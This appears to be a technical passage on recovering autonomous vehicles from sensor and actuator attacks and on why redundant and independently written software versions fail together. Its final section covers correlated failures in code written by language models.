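Three methods from before 2025 take different approaches. DeLorean removes only the sensors it diagnoses as compromised. *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) trains a recovery controller to follow the rules of the vehicle's mission. *Control barrier function based attack-recovery with provable guarantees* (Garg, Sanfelice and Cardenas, 2022) uses a mathematical boundary around the safe states.

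| Earlier work | What it trusts | What it guarantees | Platforms | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeLorean | Saved states, a model of the vehicle and the sensors that pass diagnosis | No proof of safety | Four real and two simulated drones and rovers | 93% of cases |
| SpecGuard | The same, plus a controller trained in simulation | No proof of safety | One drone and one rover of each kind, real and simulated | 92.1% of simulated missions with sudden, obvious attacks |
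| Barrier functions | The measured state, a model and enough actuators that the attacker can't reach | The vehicle stays in the safe region, within stated limits on the attack and disturbances | One simulated drone | A demonstration with an attack on its motors |

The two success rates are not directly comparable because DeLorean's missions succeeded if the vehicle finished within 10 meters of its destination, while SpecGuard's had to finish within 5 meters. Both studies altered the sensor readings in software instead of sending false physical signals to the sensors.

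### Removing only the attacked sensors

Some recovery methods ignore every sensor after an alarm because any of them could be compromised, but this discards useful information. Dash and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a linear-quadratic recovery method from 2021. They corrupted the satellite position and accelerometer readings of a real drone during takeoff. Without a current altitude measurement, the recovery controller flew the drone to 18 meters instead of 10. In a second attack, during landing, the drone touched down about 20 seconds late and 15 meters from its destination.

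DeLorean first tries to identify the compromised sensors. It tracks how much each part of the vehicle's state, such as its altitude or heading, changes from one measurement to the next. The researchers set a limit for each change at the median plus three standard deviations, based on 15 to 25 attack-free missions per vehicle. If two successive changes exceed the limit, DeLorean treats the corresponding sensor as compromised. It then calculates that sensor's part of the state from the saved states and the vehicle model, while the other sensors continue to supply current data. In a similar mission on the real drone, DeLorean kept the deviation during takeoff to 1.5 meters, and the drone landed at its destination.

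In simulation, the diagnosis identified the attacked sensors in 95% of cases on average, compared with 56% to 63% for three methods that checked each residual against a threshold. The researchers then ran 100 missions per simulated vehicle with each recovery method, and the table gives the percentage that succeeded.

| Types of sensor attacked | DeLorean | Linear-quadratic recovery without diagnosis | PID-Piper | Software sensors |
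|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% | 100% | 64% |
| 2 | 100% | 84% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 100% | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 88% | 82% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 (all) | 82% | 82% | 0% | 0% |

PID-Piper uses a learned model to correct the vehicle's commands, and the software-sensor method replaces sensor readings with a model's predictions. Both tolerate some model error, but the error grows too large when several sensors give false readings. Every vehicle using either method crashed when three or more types of sensor were under attack.

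Diagnosis adds little when nearly all sensors are compromised. When all five sensor types are under attack, DeLorean has no healthy sensor to use and performs exactly like the method without diagnosis. The tests also omitted obstacles, which are much of the problem for a car in traffic, because the researchers assumed that separate software would avoid them.

### Learning to recover within the mission's rules

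A recovery that prevents a crash can still take a drone into restricted airspace or too close to a building. SpecGuard defines 12 rules in a formal language for conditions over time. They include always staying more than 5 meters from obstacles and reaching each waypoint within a set time.

They then trained the recovery controller by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in simulation and learns from a numerical reward. The reward measures how well the vehicle complies with each rule, so it falls as the vehicle nears an obstacle, before any collision. When the reward registered only whether each rule was met, the controller broke about 25% of the rules tested even without an attack, compared with none under the graded reward.

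In a second stage of SpecGuard's training, another program learned to choose attacks that made the recovery fail. Training against unlimited false data would have been impractical, so SpecGuard first uses DeLorean's state reconstruction to reduce the error, then trains the controller to handle the remaining error.

In 1,200 simulated missions with sudden attacks, SpecGuard prevented about 86% of the rule violations that the attacks were designed to cause. None of its failed recoveries ended in a collision. On the same test, DeLorean completed about 46% of its missions, and 81% of its failures involved a collision. The test environments included obstacles, which DeLorean's own tests did not.

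The comparison may also understate what DeLorean can do. Dash and colleagues describe it as returning control to the vehicle's original controller, but the DeLorean study used a dedicated recovery controller. When Dash and colleagues removed SpecGuard's learned controller and gave the reconstructed state to the vehicle's original controller, 45.8% of missions succeeded, almost the same as their figure for DeLorean.

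SpecGuard also worked in 18 of 20 missions on a real drone and all 20 on a real rover. It is designed for attacks on one type of sensor at a time. When the researchers attacked satellite positioning and the gyroscope together in 600 simulated missions, it failed to prevent violations in 24% of them. Its learned controller has a broader goal than DeLorean's, but there is no proof of how it will behave in situations outside its training.

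### Keeping away from the boundary

A control barrier function assigns a number B to each state of the vehicle. In Garg and colleagues' version, B is zero or negative when the state is safe and positive when it is unsafe. The vehicle stays safe if B never rises past zero, so the method limits how fast B may rise as it approaches zero.

Suppose a car has one meter of room on each side of the lane's center. If it is e meters from the center, engineers could use B = e² − 1 and allow B to rise by at most −0.5B per second. A car 0.5 meters from the center and drifting outward at 0.2 meters per second is within the limit, because B is rising by 0.2 per second and may rise by 0.375. At 0.9 meters from the center, the same drift raises B by 0.36 per second, but the limit is only 0.095, so the monitor raises an alarm. A recovery controller repeatedly solves a small optimization problem to find a command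 that keeps B's rate of increase within the limit.

Garg and colleagues prove that their monitor detects every attack that could push the vehicle out of the safe region. It can raise false alarms, and it is designed to ignore attacks too weak to cause such harm. The recovery guarantee requires knowing in advance a limit on the errors in the vehicle model, the longest possible attack, the shortest gap between attacks, and which actuators are vulnerable. The remaining actuators must also be able to keep the vehicle safe whatever the attacker does with the vulnerable ones.

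This work covers attacks on actuators, such as a drone's motors. False sensor data can make the method give wrong results, as it can with the monitor in a Simplex design, because the method calculates B from the measured state. The method could still help with steering after a sensor attack if the car replaces the measured state with a recovered estimate and leaves room for the estimate's error. In the example, a possible error of 0.3 meters would reduce the usable room on each side from 1 to 0.7 meters.

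### Choosing a safe destination with AI

Recovery controllers usually need a target that someone chose before the trip. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing the target during the flight, using a language model that can interpret images. A conventional recovery controller would still do the steering.

In one example, a drone detects an attack near four buildings, two of them crowded. A model receives the camera image with a coordinate grid and returns possible landing areas, each with a reason. It should choose the empty buildings. Because a suggested area could be unsafe or unreachable, a planned program would check each one before the drone flies there. Other planned changes are to shrink the model to under 0.2 billion parameters for speed and to combine its answers to several partly masked inputs,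 so that an attacker can't easily change the result.

The proposal's experiments tested only the underlying recovery controller, not the AI part. The controller performed slightly better when it could use the remaining healthy sensors than when it ignored them all. The proposed checker would be essential to safety and would need reliable information about people and obstacles. A drone could run the model regularly before any attack and keep a short list of checked landing areas, so that a slow answer wouldn't use up the time available for recovery.

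### TRACER and adaptive cruise control

*TRACER* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) applied recovery to adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep a safe gap behind the vehicle ahead. To decide when to start recovery, TRACER uses a standard car-following model that gives the car's acceleration from its speed, the gap and the relative speed of the vehicle ahead. From this model, it calculates how strongly the acceleration should respond to a small change in each of the three. It starts recovery when any of these responses falls outside its normal range, which the researchers found from attack-free driving.

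With the study's model settings, a car traveling at 25 meters per second with a gap of 34 meters changes its acceleration by about 0.07 meters per second squared for each extra meter of gap. If an attacker makes the gap appear to be 60 meters, the calculated change per meter falls to about 0.013. This drop would trigger recovery if all the gaps in normal driving were close to 34 meters.

Once triggered, one neural network reconstructs the true gap and speeds from the last eight measurements, or 0.8 seconds of data. A second network chooses the next speed. It learned to imitate simulated normal driving from clean data and data with added noise.

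TRACER triggered in all 60 test episodes, ten for each of six types of attack. It took less than 0.1 seconds for five of the types. The sixth froze the speed reading at its value when the attack began. In steady traffic this false value was nearly correct at first, and TRACER took 8.68 seconds on average to trigger. A car at 25 meters per second travels about 217 meters in that time.

During 30-second attacks, TRACER's average error was 0.21 to 0.41 meters in the gap and 0.07 to 0.12 meters per second in speed. It had the smallest gap error of the seven recovery methods tested for every type of attack, though for two types its lead was only a few millimeters, far less than the variation between runs. The clearest improvement came when the attack made the car follow a more distant vehicle, with a gap error of 0.21 meters compared with 0.77 for the next best method.

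These results come from a simulation of six vehicles on a 300-meter, single-lane ring road. They don't cover steering or traffic that cuts in. The tests measured how reliably and quickly the trigger responded to attacks, but not how often it would start a needless recovery in ordinary driving. A range based on steady traffic might be too narrow for heavy braking or a sudden gap ahead.

### Restarting from protected memory

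Restart-based recovery deals with an attacker who has altered the vehicle's software. The computer reboots and replaces the altered program with a trusted copy from read-only memory while the vehicle keeps moving. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2017) relies on inertia to prevent even an attacker with complete control from making a physical system unsafe instantly.

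*Securing Real-Time Internet-of-Things* (2017) describes how this works on a drone. A separate hardware timer forces the computer to restart, and the trusted software then runs briefly before any other program. If the drone is too close to the edge of its safe flight zone, a safety controller flies it back. The trusted software also calculates when the next restart must happen and sets the timer. Nobody can change the timer until after that restart, so an attacker who later takes over the main program can't postpone it. While the trusted software runs, the computer disables its external connections, according to *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (2022).

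The timing must satisfy

T_run + T_restart ≤ T_safe

where T_run is the time the main program runs between the trusted period and the next restart, and T_restart is the time the restart takes. T_safe is the longest the vehicle can go without trustworthy control and still be recoverable by the safety controller. Reachability analysis can supply this figure. The calculation has to assume that the attacker takes over as soon as the main program starts.

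For example, a drone is hovering 50 meters from the nearest obstacle, and both the attacker and the safety controller can accelerate it at 5 meters per second squared. If the motors keep following the attacker's last command during the restart, T_safe is about 3.2 seconds, because the drone covers 25 meters while the attacker accelerates it and needs the other 25 to stop. A one-second restart leaves about 2.2 seconds for the main program. A car that has 0.85 meters of room to the side and can accelerate sideways at 3 meters per second squared has a T_safe of only about half a second. If its driving computer takes longer than that to restart, a second, protected computer would have to steer in the meantime.

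Shorter running times between restarts give an attacker less time to do damage, but the vehicle spends more of its time restarting. *Combining Switching Mechanism with Re-Initialization and Anomaly Detection for Resiliency* (2024) calculates a minimum running time sufficient to keep the system's state within bounds. It also combines restarts with switching among several controllers, though more controllers take more work to build and maintain.

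Some designs restart only after the software crashes. This avoids unnecessary restarts, but an attacker who keeps the program running can stay in control. Restarting also doesn't stop a false satellite signal, because the receiver will pick it up again once the computer is back. The trusted copy of the software may also contain the flaw that let the attacker in, so the intrusion can happen again after every restart.

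### When every sensor is under attack

With no trustworthy sensors, a vehicle can rely only on its saved states, its commands and a model of its motion. DeLorean succeeded in 80% of such missions on real drones and rovers. None of these vehicles crashed, and those that failed ended an average of 15.6 meters from their targets. That is good for a drone over an open field, but a car must be accurate to within a meter. The five types of sensor in the study measured only the vehicle's own position and motion. A car that also lost its cameras, lidar and radar would be unable to detect obstacles.

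Such a car should normally brake at once along the last path it can trust. Even this can fail, because a moderate stop from 30 meters per second takes 113 meters, and a heading error of half a degree over that distance would put the car a meter to the side. A few well-protected sensors, such as wheel-speed sensors and a gyroscope in a shielded case, could make the stop much more accurate.

### When the attack persists

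A roadside transmitter may affect a passing car only briefly. Dash and colleagues assumed a maximum range of 200 meters in their DeLorean tests. With that range in either direction, a car traveling at 30 meters per second would cross the 400-meter zone in about 13 seconds. A transmitter in a following vehicle could keep attacking for the whole trip. Roll-forward errors would eventually become too large, and the attack would exceed the time limit in the barrier-function proof.

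The vehicle then needs a way to operate without the compromised part. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (Oliveira, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this and applies it to a manufacturing system. The method covers attackers who can switch on actions that the controller has forbidden. After detecting an attack, the controller moves the system to a group of states in which those actions are impossible and keeps it there. The route must avoid every state in which the attacker could interfere, including states the system could enter through events the controller can't prevent. Some systems have no such route, but engineers can check for one in advance.

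A car could follow the same principle after an attack on its satellite receiver by staying on roads where lidar and lane markings give a reliable position, and ignoring the receiver until someone has inspected it. Switching the receiver back on when its data looks normal is riskier, because the attacker can pause and start again. Each pause may also be too short for the car to record clean checkpoints. Garg and colleagues' method handles repeated attacks only if the vehicle can return to a sufficiently safe state during the shortest gap between them.

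### When an attacker can trigger the recovery

An attacker may want to trigger the vehicle's recovery response, just as someone may block a car's lidar to make it stop. Many drones land after a failure, which could deliver the drone to the attacker.

Requiring a second check reduces needless recoveries. DeLorean runs its diagnosis separately from its attack detector, and in simulated wind it started a needless recovery in 5% of missions, compared with 15% to 20% for the other diagnosis methods. This test measured only false alarms caused by wind. If an attacker corrupts a sensor, both checks should confirm it, and the recovery will start as designed.

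The better protection is to make the response no more disruptive than necessary. If a car with a false satellite position can continue safely on lidar and cameras, the attacker gains little by triggering the recovery. But if the car can only respond with an emergency stop, the attacker can choose where it stops, such as in a tunnel or on a blind bend. Restarting the computer after a software crash has the same weakness, because anyone who can repeatedly crash the main program can keep the computer rebooting and leave the vehicle without its normal controller.

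## Why redundant copies and independently designed versions fail together

If the trusted copy of a computer's software has a flaw, the flaw remains after the computer restarts from that copy, and a second computer running the same copy has it too. Spare channels protect a car only if they keep working when others fail, so the value of redundancy depends on how often channels fail together.

### Two-out-of-three voting

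Suppose three channels each calculate a braking command, and a voter acts on any command that at least two of them agree on. Each channel works for the whole trip with probability r, and the channels fail independently. The probability that all three work is r³, and the probability that exactly two work is 3r²(1 − r). Adding these gives the reliability of the system:

R = 3r² − 2r³

If r is 0.99, R is about 0.9997. Voting reduces the probability of failure from 1% to about 0.03%.

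The gain shrinks as the channels get worse, and if r drops below 0.5, three channels are less reliable than one. Three channels fail 2.8% of the time instead of 10% when r = 0.9, but 65% instead of 60% when r = 0.4, because at least two of the three have usually failed.

Voting suits short missions because a channel is less likely to still be working the longer it runs. Suppose each channel fails at a constant rate and lasts 10,000 hours on average. Over a ten-hour day, the probability of failure is 0.1% for one channel and about 0.0003% for the three-channel system. After about 6,900 hours without repair, the probability r that a channel still works has fallen to 0.5, and the three-channel system is no more reliable than a single channel. The three-channel system also has a shorter average life than a single channel, about 8,300 hours, because it stops working as soon as two channels have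 failed. A car therefore keeps the benefit of voting only if someone finds and repairs failed channels between trips.

The formula also holds only if the voter never fails. In the example with r = 0.99, a voter with a 0.1% chance of failing would cause most of the system's failures.

### Channels that send different values to different receivers

Voting works only if every receiver sees the same votes. A damaged connector or a weak signal can cause a Byzantine fault, in which one computer reads "brake" and another reads "continue" from the same sender.

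Three computers can't always reach agreement if one of them is faulty and can send false or conflicting messages. Suppose computer A sends "brake" to B and "continue" to C, and B then reports to C that it received "brake." C would receive the same messages if A had sent "continue" to both and B had reported it wrongly, so C can't determine whether A or B is faulty.

A fourth computer, D, solves the problem. If A sends "brake" to B and D but "continue" to C, and all three pass on what they received, each ends up with two copies of "brake" and one of "continue," so they all choose "brake." If A is healthy and D is faulty, B and C each have A's true message twice, once from A and once from the other, and can outvote D.

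Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that guaranteeing agreement despite f such faults requires at least 3f + 1 participants, which means four for one fault and seven for two. The bound applies when messages are unsigned. If A signed its messages in a way that B couldn't forge, C could check what A had sent to B, and fewer participants would be enough.

### The beta factor

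The voting formula assumes that channels fail independently, but channels in the same car may share a power supply, a cooling system or a design fault. The beta-factor model assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures comes from shared causes that disable every channel at once, and that the rest are independent.

If each channel fails with probability q, the two-out-of-three system fails with a probability of approximately

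3[(1 − β)q]² + βq

With q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the shared part contributes 0.1% and the independent part about 0.024%. The total, about 0.12%, is four times the figure for fully independent channels.

| Design, with channels that each fail 1% of the time | Probability of system failure |
|---|---|
| One channel | 1% |
| Three channels, all failures independent | 0.03% |
| Three channels, 10% of failures shared | 0.12% |
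| Five channels, 10% of failures shared | 0.10% |
| Three channels, 5% of failures shared | 0.08% |

Adding two more channels helps less than halving the shared fraction, because extra channels don't reduce the 0.1% chance of a shared failure. Shared failures matter even more when the channels are more reliable. If each channel fails 0.1% of the time and β is still 0.1, shared failures cause about 98% of system failures, and the system fails about 34 times as often as the independent formula predicts.

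The model is crude because it treats every shared failure as disabling all the channels, whereas a real one may disable only two out of three. Engineers must also estimate β from failure records or judgment, and a new design has few records. Even so, a rough estimate of β gives a more realistic result than assuming β is zero.

### Identical copies: Ariane 501

For some design faults, β is close to 1. On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. It carried two identical motion-measuring units, one active and one on standby, running the same software.

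The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't hold values above 32,767. The number was too large, so the conversion failed and each unit shut down, as its specification required after such an error. The standby unit failed first, one 72-millisecond data cycle before the active one, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. The computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles sharply.

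The faulty code came from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal velocity more slowly, and it served no purpose on Ariane 5 after liftoff. The standby unit gave no protection because the number was too large for both units. The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, criticized a design approach that provided only for random hardware failures.

Identical copies sometimes protect against software faults. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes Tandem computers that ran two copies of the same software without exact synchronisation. This arrangement tolerated 82% of software failures, because many of them occurred only in a particular internal state that the two computers did not reach at the same time. Identical copies did not protect Ariane, because the fault depended on the rocket's velocity, which was the same for both units.

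### An experiment with 27 versions

The usual defense against shared software faults is N-version programming, in which separate teams write N programs from the same specification and a voter compares the outputs. Early analyses assumed the programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

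Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that uses simulated radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked separately and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all the versions on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

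Each version was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight failed. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would predict only about 126 such inputs.

Some pairs were much further from independence. One version from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on 936, including all 323 on which the Virginia version failed. If the two had failed independently, they would probably have had no failures in common.

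The programmers had made similar mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot one of the two possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. Knight and Leveson attributed these errors to gaps in the programmers' knowledge, not to the specification. About half of the faults they found involved two or more versions.

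The experiment refuted the independence assumption for this program, but N-version programming still reduced failures. The average version failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000, while the average group of three versions with a voter failed on about 4 in 100,000. Voting therefore made failures about 18 times rarer, though independence would have made them several hundred times rarer.

Those are averages, and individual groups varied widely. Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions. An engineer who builds one system therefore can't rely on the average result.

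### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avižienis, a leading developer of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that Knight and Leveson's experiment had used a casual programming process with too little testing, and that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. *Software Fault Tolerance* (Avižienis, 1990) describes such a process, with explicit diversity requirements, rules for isolating teams and protocols for communicating with them.

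The critics pointed to their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages. Of the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs, only one pair was identical. Testing after acceptance revealed five more faults, including another identical pair.

In their 1990 paper *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults can't show whether programs fail independently. What matters for voting is whether programs fail on the same input, and different faults can cause that too. The Los Angeles team had not published the analysis needed to test for independence. Knight and Leveson also noted that their own versions failed less often than those in the critics' earlier experiments for which failure rates were available.

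They also argued that the Los Angeles process limited diversity. Its specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, whereas theirs was six pages long and stated only what the program had to do. Comparing intermediate results, as the Los Angeles design did, further restricts how each team can write its program. Designers who have a voter compare more values to keep the versions in step must therefore make the programs more alike.

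Knight and Leveson had the stronger case on independence. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities. The experiment reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson, even though its development method was close to that of their critics. A stricter process might still reduce shared failures, but the critics had no controlled comparison to show this.

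The critics pointed out that Knight and Leveson counted the system as having failed whenever a majority of versions failed, even if their wrong answers differed. This matters for cars because a voter that receives three different steering commands can detect the problem and the car can start a fallback, but if two of the three versions give the same wrong command, the car follows it.

In some systems, detecting a fault is enough. The Airbus A310 compares two separately written programs for its slats and flaps, and disconnects the system if their outputs differ for too long, because the crew can still land safely without it. A Swedish railway system turns its signals red when its two programs disagree. A moving car can't disconnect its steering, so it needs another channel that can steer it to a stop.

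### Why some inputs defeat many versions

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained that programs can fail together even if their programmers never influence one another, because some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others.

Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. It is the proportion of versions that would fail on x if a very large number of teams wrote the program. If two teams work independently, the probability that both their versions fail on x is θ(x)².

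The car doesn't choose its inputs, so the probability of a joint failure is the average of θ(x)² over all the inputs it may meet, weighted by how often each occurs. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average over inputs, and Var is the variance, which measures how much θ differs between inputs. E[θ]² is the probability that independence would give. Since a variance can't be negative, the true probability is at least that high, and the two are equal only if every input is equally difficult.

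For example, suppose θ is 0.1 on 1% of inputs and 0.0001 on the rest. The average version fails with a probability of

0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.0011

Independence predicts that two versions fail together with a probability of 0.0011², or about 1.2 in a million. The true probability is

0.01 × 0.1² + 0.99 × 0.0001² = 0.0001

Both versions fail together on 100 in a million inputs, about 83 times the rate predicted by assuming independent failures. A failure of one version is strong evidence that the input is hard, so it raises the chance that the other also fails from about 0.1% to 9%. The pair is still 11 times less likely to fail completely than a single version, provided that something can select the correct output when only one fails.

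Failures are dependent because θ, the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input, varies between inputs, so a low average failure rate doesn't guarantee independence. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and the goal is a voting system that fails less than once in a billion. Five versions would be enough if they failed independently, but with a plausible spread of difficulty across inputs, it takes 17.

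If most programmers get an input wrong, adding versions to a majority vote makes failure on that input more likely. On an input with θ = 0.6, a single version fails 60% of the time, a vote among three fails about 65% of the time and a vote among five about 68%. The same reversal occurs for hardware channels with r below 0.5, but in software it can affect a few inputs even when the average version is very reliable. Eckhardt and Lee prove that voting can't increase the average probability of failure if no input has a θ above 0.5.

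The model explains why versions can fail together, but it is hard to use for predicting a new system's reliability. Measuring θ for one input would require many separately written versions, and a car manufacturer will have only two or three. Real teams may also be less independent than the model assumes, for example because they use the same textbook, software library or incorrect specification, which would make joint failures still more likely.

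### Different methods and negative covariance

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions that teams develop by different methods, such as different programming languages, algorithms or testing procedures. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A for method A and θ_B for method B. The probability of a joint failure is then

P(both fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

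The covariance, Cov, is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Negative covariance makes joint failures rarer than they would be if the versions failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee's model rules this out for versions developed by the same method.

The earlier example shows how much the choice of methods could matter. Suppose each method still fails with probability 0.1 on 1% of inputs and 0.0001 on the rest, but the hard inputs may differ between methods.

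| Share of method A's hard inputs that are also hard for method B | Probability that both versions fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 in a million | 83 times as likely |
| Half | 50 in a million | 41 times as likely |
| 1% | 1.2 in a million | The same |
| None | 0.2 in a million | About one-sixth as likely |

Even a small overlap in hard inputs makes two methods much more likely to fail together. Methods that share half of their hard inputs are only half as likely to fail together as identical copies. To fail together as rarely as independent methods, they can share only 1% of their hard inputs. Engineers therefore need to know which inputs each method fails on, not just how different the programs look.

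The flight controls of the Airbus A320 are deliberately diverse. Two computers control the elevators and ailerons, and three computers of another type control the spoilers and can also take over the elevators. Different manufacturers built the two types, using different processors. Each computer has one part that issues commands and another that monitors them, with separate software for each, so the aircraft has four different flight-control programs. If the two parts of a computer disagree by too much, it disengages and another computer takes over. The pilots also have a mechanical backup for the rudder and the horizontal stabilizer.

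According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus treated the software diversity as an additional source of confidence and did not rely on it to get the aircraft certified. All four programs had to provide the same basic flight-control functions, so a mistake in the aircraft-level requirements could still affect them all.

The Boeing 777, by contrast, has three channels that are alike, each containing three computing lanes with different processors. Boeing decided against separately written software because keeping programming teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which it considered an important defense against mistakes in the requirements. Writing software separately can therefore reduce one source of shared failures while making another, mistakes in the requirements, harder to find.

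### One better version or several diverse ones

A company that can afford three versions could instead spend the money on improving one. The better choice depends on what the extra versions cost, how much voting helps and how much the same money would improve a single version.

The extra work needed for a second version varies by development phase. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (Baudry and Monperrus, 2014) summarizes a study by Karama Kanoun of working hours in an industrial project. The second version added between 25% of the first version's hours, for the functional specification, and 134%, for coding and unit testing. Running both versions on the same tests can reduce the work of checking results, since any difference between them reveals an error, but this method misses errors that both versions share. The company must also coordinate the teams and maintain every version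 for years.

A single version becomes harder to improve over time because testing tends to find the faults that cause failures most often first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and removing it helps less. Littlewood and colleagues cite a set of IBM systems in which a third of the faults discovered each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use.

Les Hatton argued in 1997 that several versions are a better investment than one, especially because developers don't know how to make a single really good version. Knight and Leveson's results give this argument some support, since a single version would have to be 18 times more reliable than their average one to match their average group of three.

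The argument is weaker if the benefit of voting stops growing as the versions improve. Under the beta-factor model, for instance, voting can reduce failures by at most a factor of 1/β, which is 10 if a tenth of failures are shared. There are too few published experiments to show whether the benefit does stop growing. In an early one at Los Angeles, the versions failed on 27% of tests, and voting reduced this only to 20%. The NASA versions failed on 0.6% of inputs, and voting made failures about 30 times rarer. Knight and Leveson's versions were better still, but voting made their failures only about 18 times rarer. The benefit therefore did not grow steadily as the versions improved, though the comparison is only suggestive because the programs solved different problems.

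Much more data comes from a programming website where thousands of people submitted solutions to the same problems. Meine van der Meulen and Miguel Revilla drew random pairs of these programs and calculated how often both failed. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) conclude from this study and Knight and Leveson's work, in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, that diversity makes failures ten to a hundred times rarer on average. Van der Meulen and Revilla also found that pairs written in different programming languages did better, because programmers made different kinds of mistakes in each language.

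Their calculation counted a pair as successful if at least one program was right. This suits a nuclear shutdown system, in which either channel can stop the reactor. A car that receives two different steering commands has to choose between them, so it would benefit less. The programs were also short exercises written by volunteers, not software that a safety team had tested for years.

Using different ready-made products can provide diversity more cheaply than a second development project. Baudry and Monperrus describe a study of 181 reported bugs in four database servers, in which only four bugs affected two products and none affected more. Another study compared 13 versions of an operating system interface, and even the two most diverse versions had a shared failure rate of 9.7% for system calls. A company therefore has to check how much diversity two products provide.

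Littlewood and colleagues report that in every controlled experiment they knew of, systems with several versions were more reliable on average than single versions. These results don't show that diversity is the best use of a fixed budget, because almost no experiment compared it with spending the same money on testing or formal verification. Diversity makes most sense for a small, critical function, such as checking for obstacles or stopping the car, where a second version is affordable and the first is already hard to improve.

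Diversity also doesn't remove the need to test the combined system. Engineers need about 4,600 tests without a failure to show with 99% confidence that a program fails on no more than one in 1,000 demands. If two such programs failed independently, engineers could claim that both would fail together at most once in a million demands. Without that assumption, they would need about 4.6 million tests of the pair without a joint failure to reach the same confidence. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify the assumption at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need. Bloomfield and colleagues advise makers of autonomous vehicles not to assume independence, and to base estimates of shared failures on experiments where possible.

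### Versions written by language models

Large language models have made it much easier to write several versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started to experiment with this. But the extra versions are useful only if they fail on different inputs.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve language models on 224 programming-contest problems. Each model wrote five solutions for every combination of five programming languages and three prompt styles: a direct request for a solution, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and a request for an unconventional approach. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests and compared the failures of the rest.

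About 66% of the pairs failed together significantly more often than independence would predict on ordinary inputs, and 72% did on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input. The calculation treats all tests in each group as equally difficult, so part of this excess comes from the variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described, but joint failures undermine voting whatever their cause.

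The researchers then simulated majority voting. The average probability of passing every test for a problem rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five. To measure the value of diversity separately from the quality of the programs, they calculated the actual gain from voting as a share of the gain expected if the programs failed independently.

| How the researchers chose the versions | Share of the expected gain, three versions | Share of the expected gain, five versions |
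|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 43% | 44% |
| Same model | 27% | 24% |
| Different models | 44% | 44% |
| Same programming language | 37% | 37% |
| Different programming languages | 44% | 44% |
| Same style of prompt | 41% | 42% |
| Different styles of prompt | 44% | 44% |

Using different models helped most, and changing the prompt made little difference. Combinations of GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 59% of the expected gain with three versions and 69% with five, but some pairs of weaker models gained almost nothing.

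No combination was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, while the best pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, had 0.97. If one version is much better than the others, letting them outvote it can make the system less reliable than that version alone. In an earlier project with three human-written versions of a reactor controller, however, the voting system was more reliable than the best version.

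Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns across the tests, but most made the same underlying mistake. They used overall properties of a grid, such as its dimensions, when the solution depended on how the values were arranged. The different failure patterns made the programs seem more diverse than they were.

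The study did not include the largest models, and stronger models may fail less often or in different ways. Among the models tested, the stronger ones had less in common with other models, but repeated solutions from the same strong model still tended to fail together. Contest problems are also short and precisely specified. The researchers consider these conditions favorable to independence, since a vague specification gives every model the same chance to misunderstand it.

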